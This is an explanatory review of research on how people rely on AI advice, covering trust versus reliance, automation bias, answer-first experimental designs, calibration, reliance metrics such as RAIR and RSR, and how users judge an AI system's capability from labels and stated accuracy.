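# When people rely on AI advice: perceived capability, adaptability, uncertainty and misplaced trust

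## Trust, reliance and the study of AI advice

Reliance on AI advice is the extent to which people act on an AI system's recommendations when they make the final decision. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study it because doctors, managers, border officers and chatbot users now routinely get such advice, and they nearly always have to accept or reject it before anyone knows whether it is right.

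Suppose a pathologist has to judge a sample of lung tissue during surgery. She thinks it is benign, but a program that has analysed the same slide classifies it as malignant. If the tissue is malignant, she should switch to the program's answer. Sticking with her own would be under-reliance, which means rejecting advice she should have followed. If the tissue is benign, she should keep her answer, and switching would be over-reliance, which means following advice she should have rejected. No fixed rule prevents both errors, because always deferring to the program would mean adopting all its mistakes, and never deferring would mean rejecting its advice even when it is right.

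Strictly, appropriate reliance means following advice when, and only when, it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment. Following AI advice can therefore be appropriate even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Because experimenters know the right answers, most classify reliance by outcome instead, counting acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and rejection of right advice as under-reliance.

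The pathologist's opinion of the program is distinct from her use of its advice. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour. They linked the two using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

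A widely cited rival definition describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Recent work such as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still uses this definition and reserves "reliance" for what people do. Lee and See object that when trust includes an intention to act, its effect is easy to confuse with the effects of workload or of people's confidence in their own skill. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller completely but have no time to switch it on.

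Studies that measure both trust and reliance also find that one can change without the other, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Lin, 2026) lists several cases. In one study, people relied more on the advice as the task grew more complex and uncertain, though their trust did not change. In another, radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label did not affect their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

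### From autopilots to chatbots

The study of trust in automation is older than today's AI, and it began with accidents. Lee and See describe Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Lee and See also describe the opposite problem in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

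Parasuraman and Riley named these failures in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They also described abuse, in which managers and designers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who have to run it. Disuse, they argued, commonly starts with false alarms, because designers choose how sensitive to make an alarm without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the hours when nothing is wrong. Operators will then hear about ten false alarms for each true one, so ignoring the alarm is an understandable mistake.

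Lee and See connected misuse and disuse to trust. They drew a graph with the automation's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse. The aim is therefore to match trust to capability, which means less trust in unreliable automation. Lee and See also sorted the information on which people base their trust into three kinds: how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for.

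AI advice can be harder to evaluate than an autopilot, which either holds a heading or fails to. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that the output of a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can be partly right or can concern a question with no agreed answer, and that it is equally fluent either way. Most experiments avoid this difficulty by using tasks with a known answer, and the evidence on over-reliance is strongest for those tasks.

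Automation bias, a term from aviation research, is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong output without checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

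The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build up the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures do not carry over to practice, because the product did not exist and few hospitals would buy one that failed so often, but the experiment does show that long experience only partly protects against wrong advice.

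Radiologists can also give AI advice too little weight. In an experiment first circulated in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that this kept AI predictions from improving radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists also wrongly treated the predictions and their own information as independent evidence.

Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation describe general tendencies rather than errors on particular cases. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, typically after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. In algorithm appreciation, people give the same advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm rather than another person.

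### Answer, advice, answer

Dratsch's comparison sets mammograms with right AI suggestions against mammograms with wrong ones, so it cannot show how the same radiologists would have rated the second group without AI suggestions. They would surely have beaten 19.8%, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

In the standard experiment on AI advice, the participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, then answers again and may keep or change the first answer. Psychologists developed this set-up to study advice between people and called it the judge-advisor system, in which the judge decides and the advisor only recommends. It now dominates the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them took a first answer before showing the advice.

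A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. An experimenter who sees only the advice and the final answer can only sort these into four pairs. For example, the experimenter cannot distinguish someone who abandoned a right answer because of bad advice from someone who was wrong from the start and happened to agree with the system. Researchers still disagree about whether to score the second person as over-reliant, but they need the first answer to tell the two cases apart.

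In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, four weeks apart, once with a program's prediction displayed and once without. They were right 91.7% of the time with the program and 83.2% without it. The program was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. That percentage alone would overstate over-reliance, because in 81 of the 93 readings the same pathologist had also been wrong without the program. In only the other 12 had the pathologist been right without the program and wrong with it.

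The figure of 12 can also mislead. It is only 0.2% of all assisted readings, but the program was wrong so rarely that this share had to be small. It is fairer to compare the 12 with the readings in which the pathologist had been right alone and the program was wrong. There were at most 39 of these: the 12, another 26 in which the pathologist still finished with the right diagnosis, and one other. So the pathologist switched to a wrong diagnosis in at least three in ten of them. Some of these switches may be ordinary inconsistency, since a pathologist who rereads a slide after four weeks will sometimes change her mind without advice. That explanation is much weaker when she gives both answers in one sitting.

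*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a similar two-visit design. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI estimates. The advice improved performance overall, but it also led experts to replace correct estimates with wrong ones at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that earlier studies had found across medicine. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

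### Showing the advice first

The alternative is to show the advice together with the question and record one answer. Many workplaces do this because it is quicker, but it leaves researchers unable to tell whether participants who agreed with the advice followed it or would have given the same answer without it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, they answered first and saw the model's prediction only if it contradicted them. On the pairs that the model got wrong, about 26% of first answers made the same mistake before any advice appeared. If the prediction had been on screen from the start, those answers would have looked like over-reliance.

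Asking people for a first answer can affect how they use advice, however, because it gives them a judgment to defend. Kokje's participants switched answers in 44% of cases where the model contradicted them, and kept their own answer in 41% of cases where they were wrong and the model was right. Order also matters in shopping. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews had most influence on people who saw them before the reviews, and that people who saw the summary afterwards often did not revise their opinion.

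In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared doctors who saw an AI's analysis before answering with doctors who answered first. Seventy doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that is now several generations old. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference between the two orders. Only the answer-first group allows a case-by-case count of the advice's effect. In that group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose on average, but they fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

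The same trial showed that a doctor's first answer can influence the AI's advice, a problem that older experiments did not have. The judge-advisor design assumes that the advice does not depend on the judge's first answer. In the answer-first group, the doctors typed their diagnoses into the chatbot, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time in that group, against 3% where the AI had gone first. A doctor who treats such agreement as a second opinion is partly relying on her own. An experimenter can prevent this by fixing the advice in advance, but a doctor using a chatbot at work usually cannot.

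### Two meanings of calibration

Writers on AI advice use "calibration" in two senses. Confidence calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a program assigns an 80% probability to each diagnosis in a batch and 80% of them are right, its confidence is calibrated at that level. Checking this requires only the program's outputs and the correct diagnoses. The same test applies to people's stated confidence. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability on the case at hand.

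A program's confidence can be well calibrated when a user's trust in it is not, and vice versa. If a program attaches 99% to every diagnosis but is right only 80% of the time, its confidence is badly calibrated. Yet a pathologist who has worked with it for a year, and reads every "99%" as "probably, but check", may trust it about as much as it deserves. Another program might give perfectly calibrated probabilities to a pathologist who accepts its 60% diagnoses as readily as its 95% ones. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution, meaning that large changes in what the system can do produce only small changes in her trust.

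The words "on the case at hand" matter because one system can be good at one task and mediocre at another. Guo and colleagues tested their program on consecutive patients and measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It did so 99% of the time when telling malignant from benign biopsies, and 85% of the time when predicting whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes. A pathologist who trusted the program equally on both tasks would trust it too much or too little on at least one of them.

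### What moves reliance

Ibrahim and colleagues draw on models in which the decision to rely on a system depends on how likely the user thinks the system is to be right, how likely she thinks she is to be right herself, and what she stands to gain or lose. Perceived capability is part of the first estimate. Users infer it, sometimes wrongly, from capability signals such as a stated accuracy, a track record or merely a fluent answer. The system's stated confidence bears on the same estimate but can change with every case, so the pathologist can in principle use it to decide which of the program's diagnoses to double-check.

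The less sure she is of her "benign" reading, the more easily the AI's advice changes her mind. This helps only if she is unsure about the slides she is getting wrong. Lin cites a study in which people who overestimated their own performance under-relied on an accurate AI.

Adaptability is a system's ability to keep or improve its accuracy as conditions change or as it receives corrections. If the hospital replaces its slide scanner, the program's record from last year is a good guide only if the program works as well on the new images. A pathologist who believes that the program learns from her corrections has a reason to forgive an error she would otherwise expect to see again, even if her belief is wrong.

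## When to follow advice, and how reliance is scored

The rule for following advice is simplest when the question is yes-or-no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the person and the AI agree, there is nothing to decide. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the person should choose the answer more likely to be right given the disagreement.

### Yes-or-no questions

Suppose a pathologist is right on 60% of a set of difficult slides and a program is right on 80%. Suppose their errors are also independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong on the slides the program gets wrong. Then the program alone is right on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the slides, and she alone is right on 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. They disagree on 44% of the slides, and the program is right in 32/44, or 73%, of those cases. This is lower than its usual 80% because her disagreement is some evidence against it.

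If the two tend to err on the same slides, the program is right in a larger share of disagreements. At the extreme, it is right on every slide that she gets right, and therefore in every disagreement. If their mistakes overlap as little as these accuracies allow, the program is right in 67% of disagreements. Its share can't fall below half, because the slides that both get right add equally to both accuracies, so whichever is more accurate overall must be right in more of the disagreements.

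A pathologist who knows only the two averages should therefore always follow the program. To do better, she needs information about the particular slide, such as how certain she is of her own answer. On slides where she has a 90% chance of being right and the program still has an 80% chance, she is right in 69% of disagreements, so she should keep her answer.

Another source is the direction of the disagreement. Suppose one slide in five is malignant, and she and the program are each as accurate on malignant slides as on benign ones. When the program classifies a slide as benign and she thinks it is malignant, the program is right 91% of the time. When it classifies a slide as malignant and she thinks it is benign, it is right only 40% of the time, because benign slides are so common that most of these malignant classifications are wrong. If she overrides the program only then, she will be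 right on about 83% of slides. People often neglect such base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) studies how this neglect interacts with class imbalance, in which one answer is much more common than the other.

The rule changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, she should call a slide malignant whenever the chance of malignancy is above 1 in 21. With the numbers above, that means whenever either her own reading or the program's output indicates malignancy.

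### Numerical estimates

When the question asks for a number, such as the percentage of tumour cells in an image, the person can choose a value between the two estimates. Bates and Granger worked out the best compromise for economic forecasts in 1969, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the work that followed, gives the general formula. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is

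w = person's error variance / (person's error variance + AI's error variance)

and the remaining weight, 1 − w, goes on the person's own estimate. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error. If the pathologist's typical error is 20 percentage points and the program's is 10, then w = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. If she estimates 60% and the program 40%, she should answer 44%. Her typical error will then be 8.9 points, slightly better than the program's 10. So when errors are independent, even the weaker judge's estimate is worth including, which is not true of a yes-or-no question when only the averages are known.

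Correlated errors shift the weight towards the more accurate source. If P and A are the typical errors of the person and the AI, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the advice becomes

w = (P² − ρPA) / (P² + A² − 2ρPA)

In the example, a correlation of 0.25 raises w from 0.8 to 0.875. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1, so the pathologist should simply adopt the program's estimate. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that averaging two estimates improves on the better one only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues treated AI predictions and their own information as independent. A pathologist who did the same in this example would give her own estimate too much weight.

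People rarely know these variances, let alone the correlation. Forecasters have the same problem, and *Forecast combinations* reports that they often do better by ignoring correlations, or by taking a simple average, than by estimating the ideal weights badly. But a simple average is a poor choice when one source is much better than the other. With it, the pathologist's typical error would be 11.2 points, worse than the program's alone. If their errors are independent, averaging beats the program only when her typical error is less than about 1.7 times the program's.

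Researchers measure the weight people give to advice by dividing how far they move their estimate by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A pathologist who moves from 60% to 52% after seeing the program's 40% has given it a weight of 0.4, half of what it should be. Giving other people's estimates too little weight is called egocentric discounting, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on advice.

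### Scoring 100 cases

Suppose the pathologist and the program each judge the same 100 slides, with the accuracies given earlier. Both are right on 48 slides, only the program is right on 32, only she is right on 12, and both are wrong on 8. She then sees the program's answers. Of the 32 slides that only the program got right, she switches to its answer on 24. Of the 12 that only she got right, she keeps her own answer on 3.

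She finishes with 48 + 24 + 3 = 75 right answers. That is 15 more than she would get alone, but always following the program would give her 80. With perfect selection, where she takes the right answer whenever she or the program has it, she would get 92. Experiments can test whether real reviewers also do worse than the AI alone.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two scores for such results. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. Here it is 24/32, or 0.75. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. Here it is 3/12, or 0.25. Both scores leave out the 56 slides on which the pathologist and the program agreed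 from the start, because her final answer can't show whether she was relying on the program or on herself.

The two scores are most informative together. The pathologist switched on 75% of the slides where switching was right, but also on 9 of the 12 where it was wrong, which is the same rate. She would have done as well by switching at random three times in four. Whenever RAIR and RSR add up to 1, as they do here, the person switches to right and wrong advice at the same rate. A total above 1 means that the person switches more often when the advice is right.

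This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, first alone and then with AI advice. Half the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half its advice was wrong.

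Without explanations, participants switched to right advice 30% of the time (RAIR) and to wrong advice 28% of the time (an RSR of 72%). These rates are similar, so participants were mostly reluctant to switch, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Explanations raised RAIR to 39%, and the fall in RSR to 69% was too small to distinguish from chance. The sum of RAIR and RSR rose from about 1.01 to 1.08, which suggests a modest gain in telling good advice from bad.

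Other measures give quite different results for the pathologist's 100 slides. The table includes several that *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used, and the older measures of over-reliance and under-reliance, which don't take the first answer into account.

| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: final answers that match the AI's | 89 of 100 | 89% |
| Switching: initial disagreements in which she adopted the AI's answer | 33 of 44 | 75% |
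| Accuracy of final answers | 75 of 100 | 75% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 27 of 44 | 61% |
| RAIR | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| RSR | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Over-reliance: wrong advice that matches her final answer | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Under-reliance: right advice that she rejected | 8 of 80 | 10% |

Her over-reliance is 85% on the older measure, which includes the 8 slides on which she made the same mistake as the program before seeing its answer. Without them it is 9 of 12, or 75%. Her under-reliance changes more, from 10% of all right advice to 25% of the right advice that contradicted her. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the older approach and ten used Schemmer's. The other two used a scheme based on whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes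 that this scheme uses odds ratios instead of proportions. Over-reliance percentages from different studies are therefore not necessarily comparable.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

The pathologist got 17 fewer answers right than perfect selection would have given her. She may have followed the program too often or too rarely overall, or she may have followed it on the wrong slides. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, proposed a way to separate these two sources of loss. (This is a different group from the Guo and colleagues who ran the lung pathology trial.)

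They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer. The pathologist's is 33 out of 44, or 75%. They compare it with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker, who has the same information and knows exactly how likely each answer is to be right given that information. They say a person over-relies if her level is above the ideal one and under-relies if it is below. Over-reliance in this sense describes her overall rate, so accepting wrong advice once does not show it.

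They then calculate the best possible score at the person's reliance level, which comes from following the AI in the same share of disagreements but choosing the most promising ones. The reliance loss is the gap between this score and the ideal decision-maker's. The discrimination loss is the gap between this score and the person's actual score, and it comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

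If every mistake by the program leaves a clue on the slide that an ideal decision-maker would notice, the ideal score is 92. Someone who had to accept the program's answer in exactly 33 disagreements could score 91 by accepting all 32 right answers and 1 wrong one. Of the pathologist's 17 lost answers, 1 is therefore reliance loss and 16 are discrimination loss.

Now suppose nothing distinguishes the program's mistakes from its correct answers. The ideal decision-maker can then do no better than follow the more accurate source every time, which scores 80. Anyone who follows the program in 75% of disagreements will score 75 on average, as the pathologist did. Her shortfall of 5 answers is all reliance loss.

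The same 100 slides can thus support opposite conclusions about her reliance on the program. If she could have noticed clues that the program was wrong, she needs help finding them; otherwise, she should follow it more. Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, and random ones, which they can't. Judging the advice case by case is worthwhile only when the errors are systematic.

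The ideal score is hard to estimate in real experiments, particularly when every case is a different piece of text. Guo, Wu and colleagues mainly used an upper limit, which assumes the ideal decision-maker knows how each case in the data turned out. This tends to exaggerate discrimination loss, because nobody could learn that much from the cases themselves. They also calculated a lower limit by grouping similar cases, and report that it supported the same conclusions.

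They applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered logic questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with AI advice scored higher than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their scores. Bansal's team suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so warning them to trust it less would not have helped much.

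An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues gave a different result. Participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it immediately. Answering first seems to have made the rate at which they followed the AI closer to ideal, without helping them choose when to follow it.

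The method assumes that the person must choose either her own answer or the AI's, so it does not cover numerical estimates, where she can settle on a value in between.

### Agreement, hindsight and time

A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show over-reliance. The pathologist overrode the program on 11 of the 100 slides and was wrong on 8 of those. She would have gotten more answers right if she had followed the program on every slide.

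If most advice is right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve an overall reliance score based on outcomes, so a rise in agreement can look like better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the share of cases with appropriate reliance, scored by outcome, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help participants tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

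Outcome-based scores also depend on facts people could not have known when they made their decisions. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) uses the hypothetical example of two identical loan applications for which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. A lender who follows the advice both times has made the same decision on the same evidence, but an outcome-based score counts one as appropriate and the other as over-reliance. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the AI was expected to do better than the person, which matches the definition of appropriate reliance given at the outset.

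This objection also applies to RAIR and RSR. If the pathologist has no way to tell when the program is wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time, but doing so results in an RSR of 0, the worst possible score.

But judging people by expectations requires someone to decide what they should have expected. Fok and Weld list several bases for that decision, including the AI's past record, the details of the case and the answer the AI gave. For example, a user who knows that a program rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and check only its all-clears. Researchers can use the framework of Guo, Wu and colleagues to calculate what people should have expected, but the result still depends on which information the researcher counts as available.

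Good reliance does not guarantee good results either. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. They accept its right answers and solve the other cases themselves. Their reliance is almost perfect, but Avery's accuracy rises only from 80% to 82%, and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Studies therefore need to report accuracy alongside any score for reliance.

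None of these scores includes the user's time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve an independent judgment only when the two conflict, and that experts can spend a lot of time resolving such conflicts. The pathologist had to reconsider 44 slides to gain 15 right answers. If each slide took her ten minutes, she spent nearly half an hour per extra right answer, which may or may not be worth it to the hospital.

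### Conversations and open-ended decisions

All the scores so far need a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer. A conversation with a chatbot may not clearly contain any of these. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who accepts a chatbot's argument for one option but then chooses the other, so it is unclear whether she relied on the chatbot. Users can also follow a chatbot's general direction while doubting particular facts, or adopt its framing of the problem without noticing.

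As replacements, they suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text survives in a user's final draft, tracking its influence from one turn to the next, planting errors to see whether users catch them, and recording whether users click on the sources. The amount of copied text shows how far someone relied on a chatbot, but not whether this was wise, since copying a correct paragraph may be the best thing to do. Planted errors come closer to testing judgment, but only for errors that researchers can define in advance.

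For questions with no agreed answer, Ibrahim and colleagues would check whether users achieved their goals, days or weeks later if necessary. They would count reliance on a chatbot as over-reliance if the user did not get the desired outcome. This raises the problem of hindsight again, because someone can follow good career advice and still be made redundant in a way nobody could have predicted.

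Raees and Papangelis also found little work on measuring reliance on generative AI. They note that most existing measures treat each interaction separately, so researchers need other measures to track people's reliance over time, for instance after a system's accuracy has dropped.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but researchers largely measure them in the same way. In a typical experiment, researchers vary how reliable the system is and count how often people follow it. They may then interpret that count as evidence about either trust or reliance. To test whether better-calibrated trust leads to more appropriate reliance, researchers have to measure trust separately, because a single number for both can't show that one leads to the other.

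Benk and Sokol also think that the usual experiments cover too narrow a class of decisions. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and is injured. A standard experiment would record appropriate reliance, because the advice was right and the hiker followed it. But the hiker may have asked the wrong question, since waiting or turning back may have been better than taking either path.

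They make the same objection to the calculations of Guo, Wu and colleagues, which require someone to settle the options and the value of each outcome beforehand. The objection matters little for a pathologist who must call a slide benign or malignant, because her options and what counts as a right answer are already fixed. It matters much more for someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, because most of that decision is working out the options and what she wants from them.

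## How users judge what an AI system can do

A pathologist can compare a program's accuracy with her own only if she knows both. Most users have no reliable figure for a system's accuracy, so they estimate it from capability signals: what they have heard about AI, an accuracy percentage in the instructions, the answers they have seen the system get right or wrong, its performance on other tasks, and its tone.

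### Labels and reputation

Before users have seen a system work, they may know little more than that it is an algorithm. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that knowing this alone can increase reliance. Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then saw advice. They relied more on the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

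Four years earlier, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had reported an apparently opposite result. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the model forecast, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may expect a lot of an algorithm at first, then quickly give up on it once they see it make mistakes. Later results don't fit this pattern neatly, though. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports that early studies consistently found algorithm aversion, while later ones found mixed effects or none. Researchers also define algorithm aversion differently, with some using the term only for people who have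 seen the algorithm perform and others for anyone who gives an algorithm's advice less weight than identical advice from a person.

In 2020, Dietvorst and Bharti suggested that a small error might make people much less willing to rely on an algorithm because they care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a nearly perfect one, and much less about the difference between a bad forecast and a worse one. Suppose a program's estimates of tumour cells are always 10 percentage points off, while a colleague is exactly right half the time and 30 points off the rest of the time. The colleague's average error is larger, at 15 points, but someone who mainly wants a perfect answer may still prefer her because the program never gives one.

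People who reject an algorithm's answer may think that algorithms are bad at the task, or they may simply dislike taking answers from them. Antoniou built a model to tell these apart. In it, an evaluator judges an answer partly by its content and partly by what she already believes about its source. Her aversion is the difference between her rating of a human's answer and her rating of an identical answer from an algorithm:

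aversion = k × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

Here k is the weight she gives to her prior belief. It equals the precision of that belief divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of the content as evidence, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The easier the content is to judge, the smaller k is.

Suppose a user believes that people are 10 points better than algorithms, and her aversion to algorithms is that gap multiplied by k, which is 0.6 for questions about economic policy and 0.1 for questions with a mathematical answer. Her belief then produces an aversion of 6 points on policy questions and 1 point on mathematical ones. A dislike of algorithms worth 6 points would produce an aversion of 6 points on both. Comparing the two kinds of question should therefore show whether belief or dislike causes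 the aversion.

Antoniou paid 349 people in the UK to judge whether five answers to economic questions were correct. All participants saw the same answers, but some believed they came from economists, others believed they came from AI chatbots, and a control group knew nothing about the source. Participants did not rate the economists' answers significantly higher on either the mathematical questions or the others, so they showed no aversion to AI. In principle, a belief in favour of one source could have cancelled out a dislike of it, but not exactly on both kinds of question, because beliefs count for less on mathematical ones.

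The result does not rule out a modest aversion. On the mathematical questions, Antoniou's test could rule out only a gap of more than about three-quarters of an answer out of five. Participants also got no feedback until the end, so they did not see the chatbots make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes.

People can also differ even when the average effect is zero. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated, with guidance labelled as coming from either people or AI. The guidance was right only half the time. Among participants who saw the AI label, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other people showed no such link in the group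 that saw the human label. Participants already held these attitudes, so the cause could be something else that AI enthusiasts have in common.

Seeing one AI system fail can make people trust others less. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. In another, by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully came to distrust AI systems in general, and they generalized more from one AI to others than from one person to others. This is reasonable if two products run on the same underlying model, but a chatbot's invented quotation is hardly evidence about a program that classifies lung tissue.

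### Stated accuracy

Users ought to learn more from an accuracy figure than from a label. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 Americans, who used facts such as age, education and working hours to judge whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants also saw suggestions from an AI model, which was right in 32 of the 40 cases. The groups received different information about the model's performance.

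| What participants saw | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion, after reading that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Suggestion with the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Suggestion with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored 80%. Participants who knew the overall accuracy scored no higher than 80%, and barely higher than those who saw only the suggestions.

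To calculate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the first would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw the share of each group that the first model had classified correctly. For one person, the display showed 80% accuracy overall and 82.5% for similar people.

The overall figure increased participants' odds of agreeing with the AI by about a third. The increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, although the estimate for wrong suggestions was too uncertain to rule out chance. So the overall figure made people more willing to follow the AI but didn't help them decide when to. The local figure more than doubled their odds of accepting a correct suggestion, and a low local figure cut their odds of accepting a wrong one by 45%.

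But for half of the wrong suggestions, the researchers deliberately chose cases where the local figure was misleadingly high. In those cases, the figure increased participants' odds of accepting the wrong suggestion by 88%.

Gurney, Wang and three colleagues presented the same experiment to a medical audience in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026). They report that showing participants the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions at all, while showing its accuracy on similar past cases did, and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original data support the first claim, although they can't exclude a small benefit. The second needs qualifying because, although participants who saw accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than the group without AI, the researchers had recruited that group separately rather than by random assignment. They scored only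 2.5 points higher than participants who saw just the AI's suggestions, a difference of roughly one and a half standard errors that could easily be chance. Participants who saw the AI's confidence did at least as well as those who saw its accuracy on similar cases.

The original data do not support the third claim. When the AI was wrong but confident, participants who saw the local figure accepted more bad suggestions than those who saw no figure. The increase was somewhat smaller than with confidence scores, but that difference could also be due to chance. The experiment was poorly suited to detecting an advantage for the local figure in such cases, because the researchers had picked people for whom confidence and local accuracy were either both above 80% or both below it.

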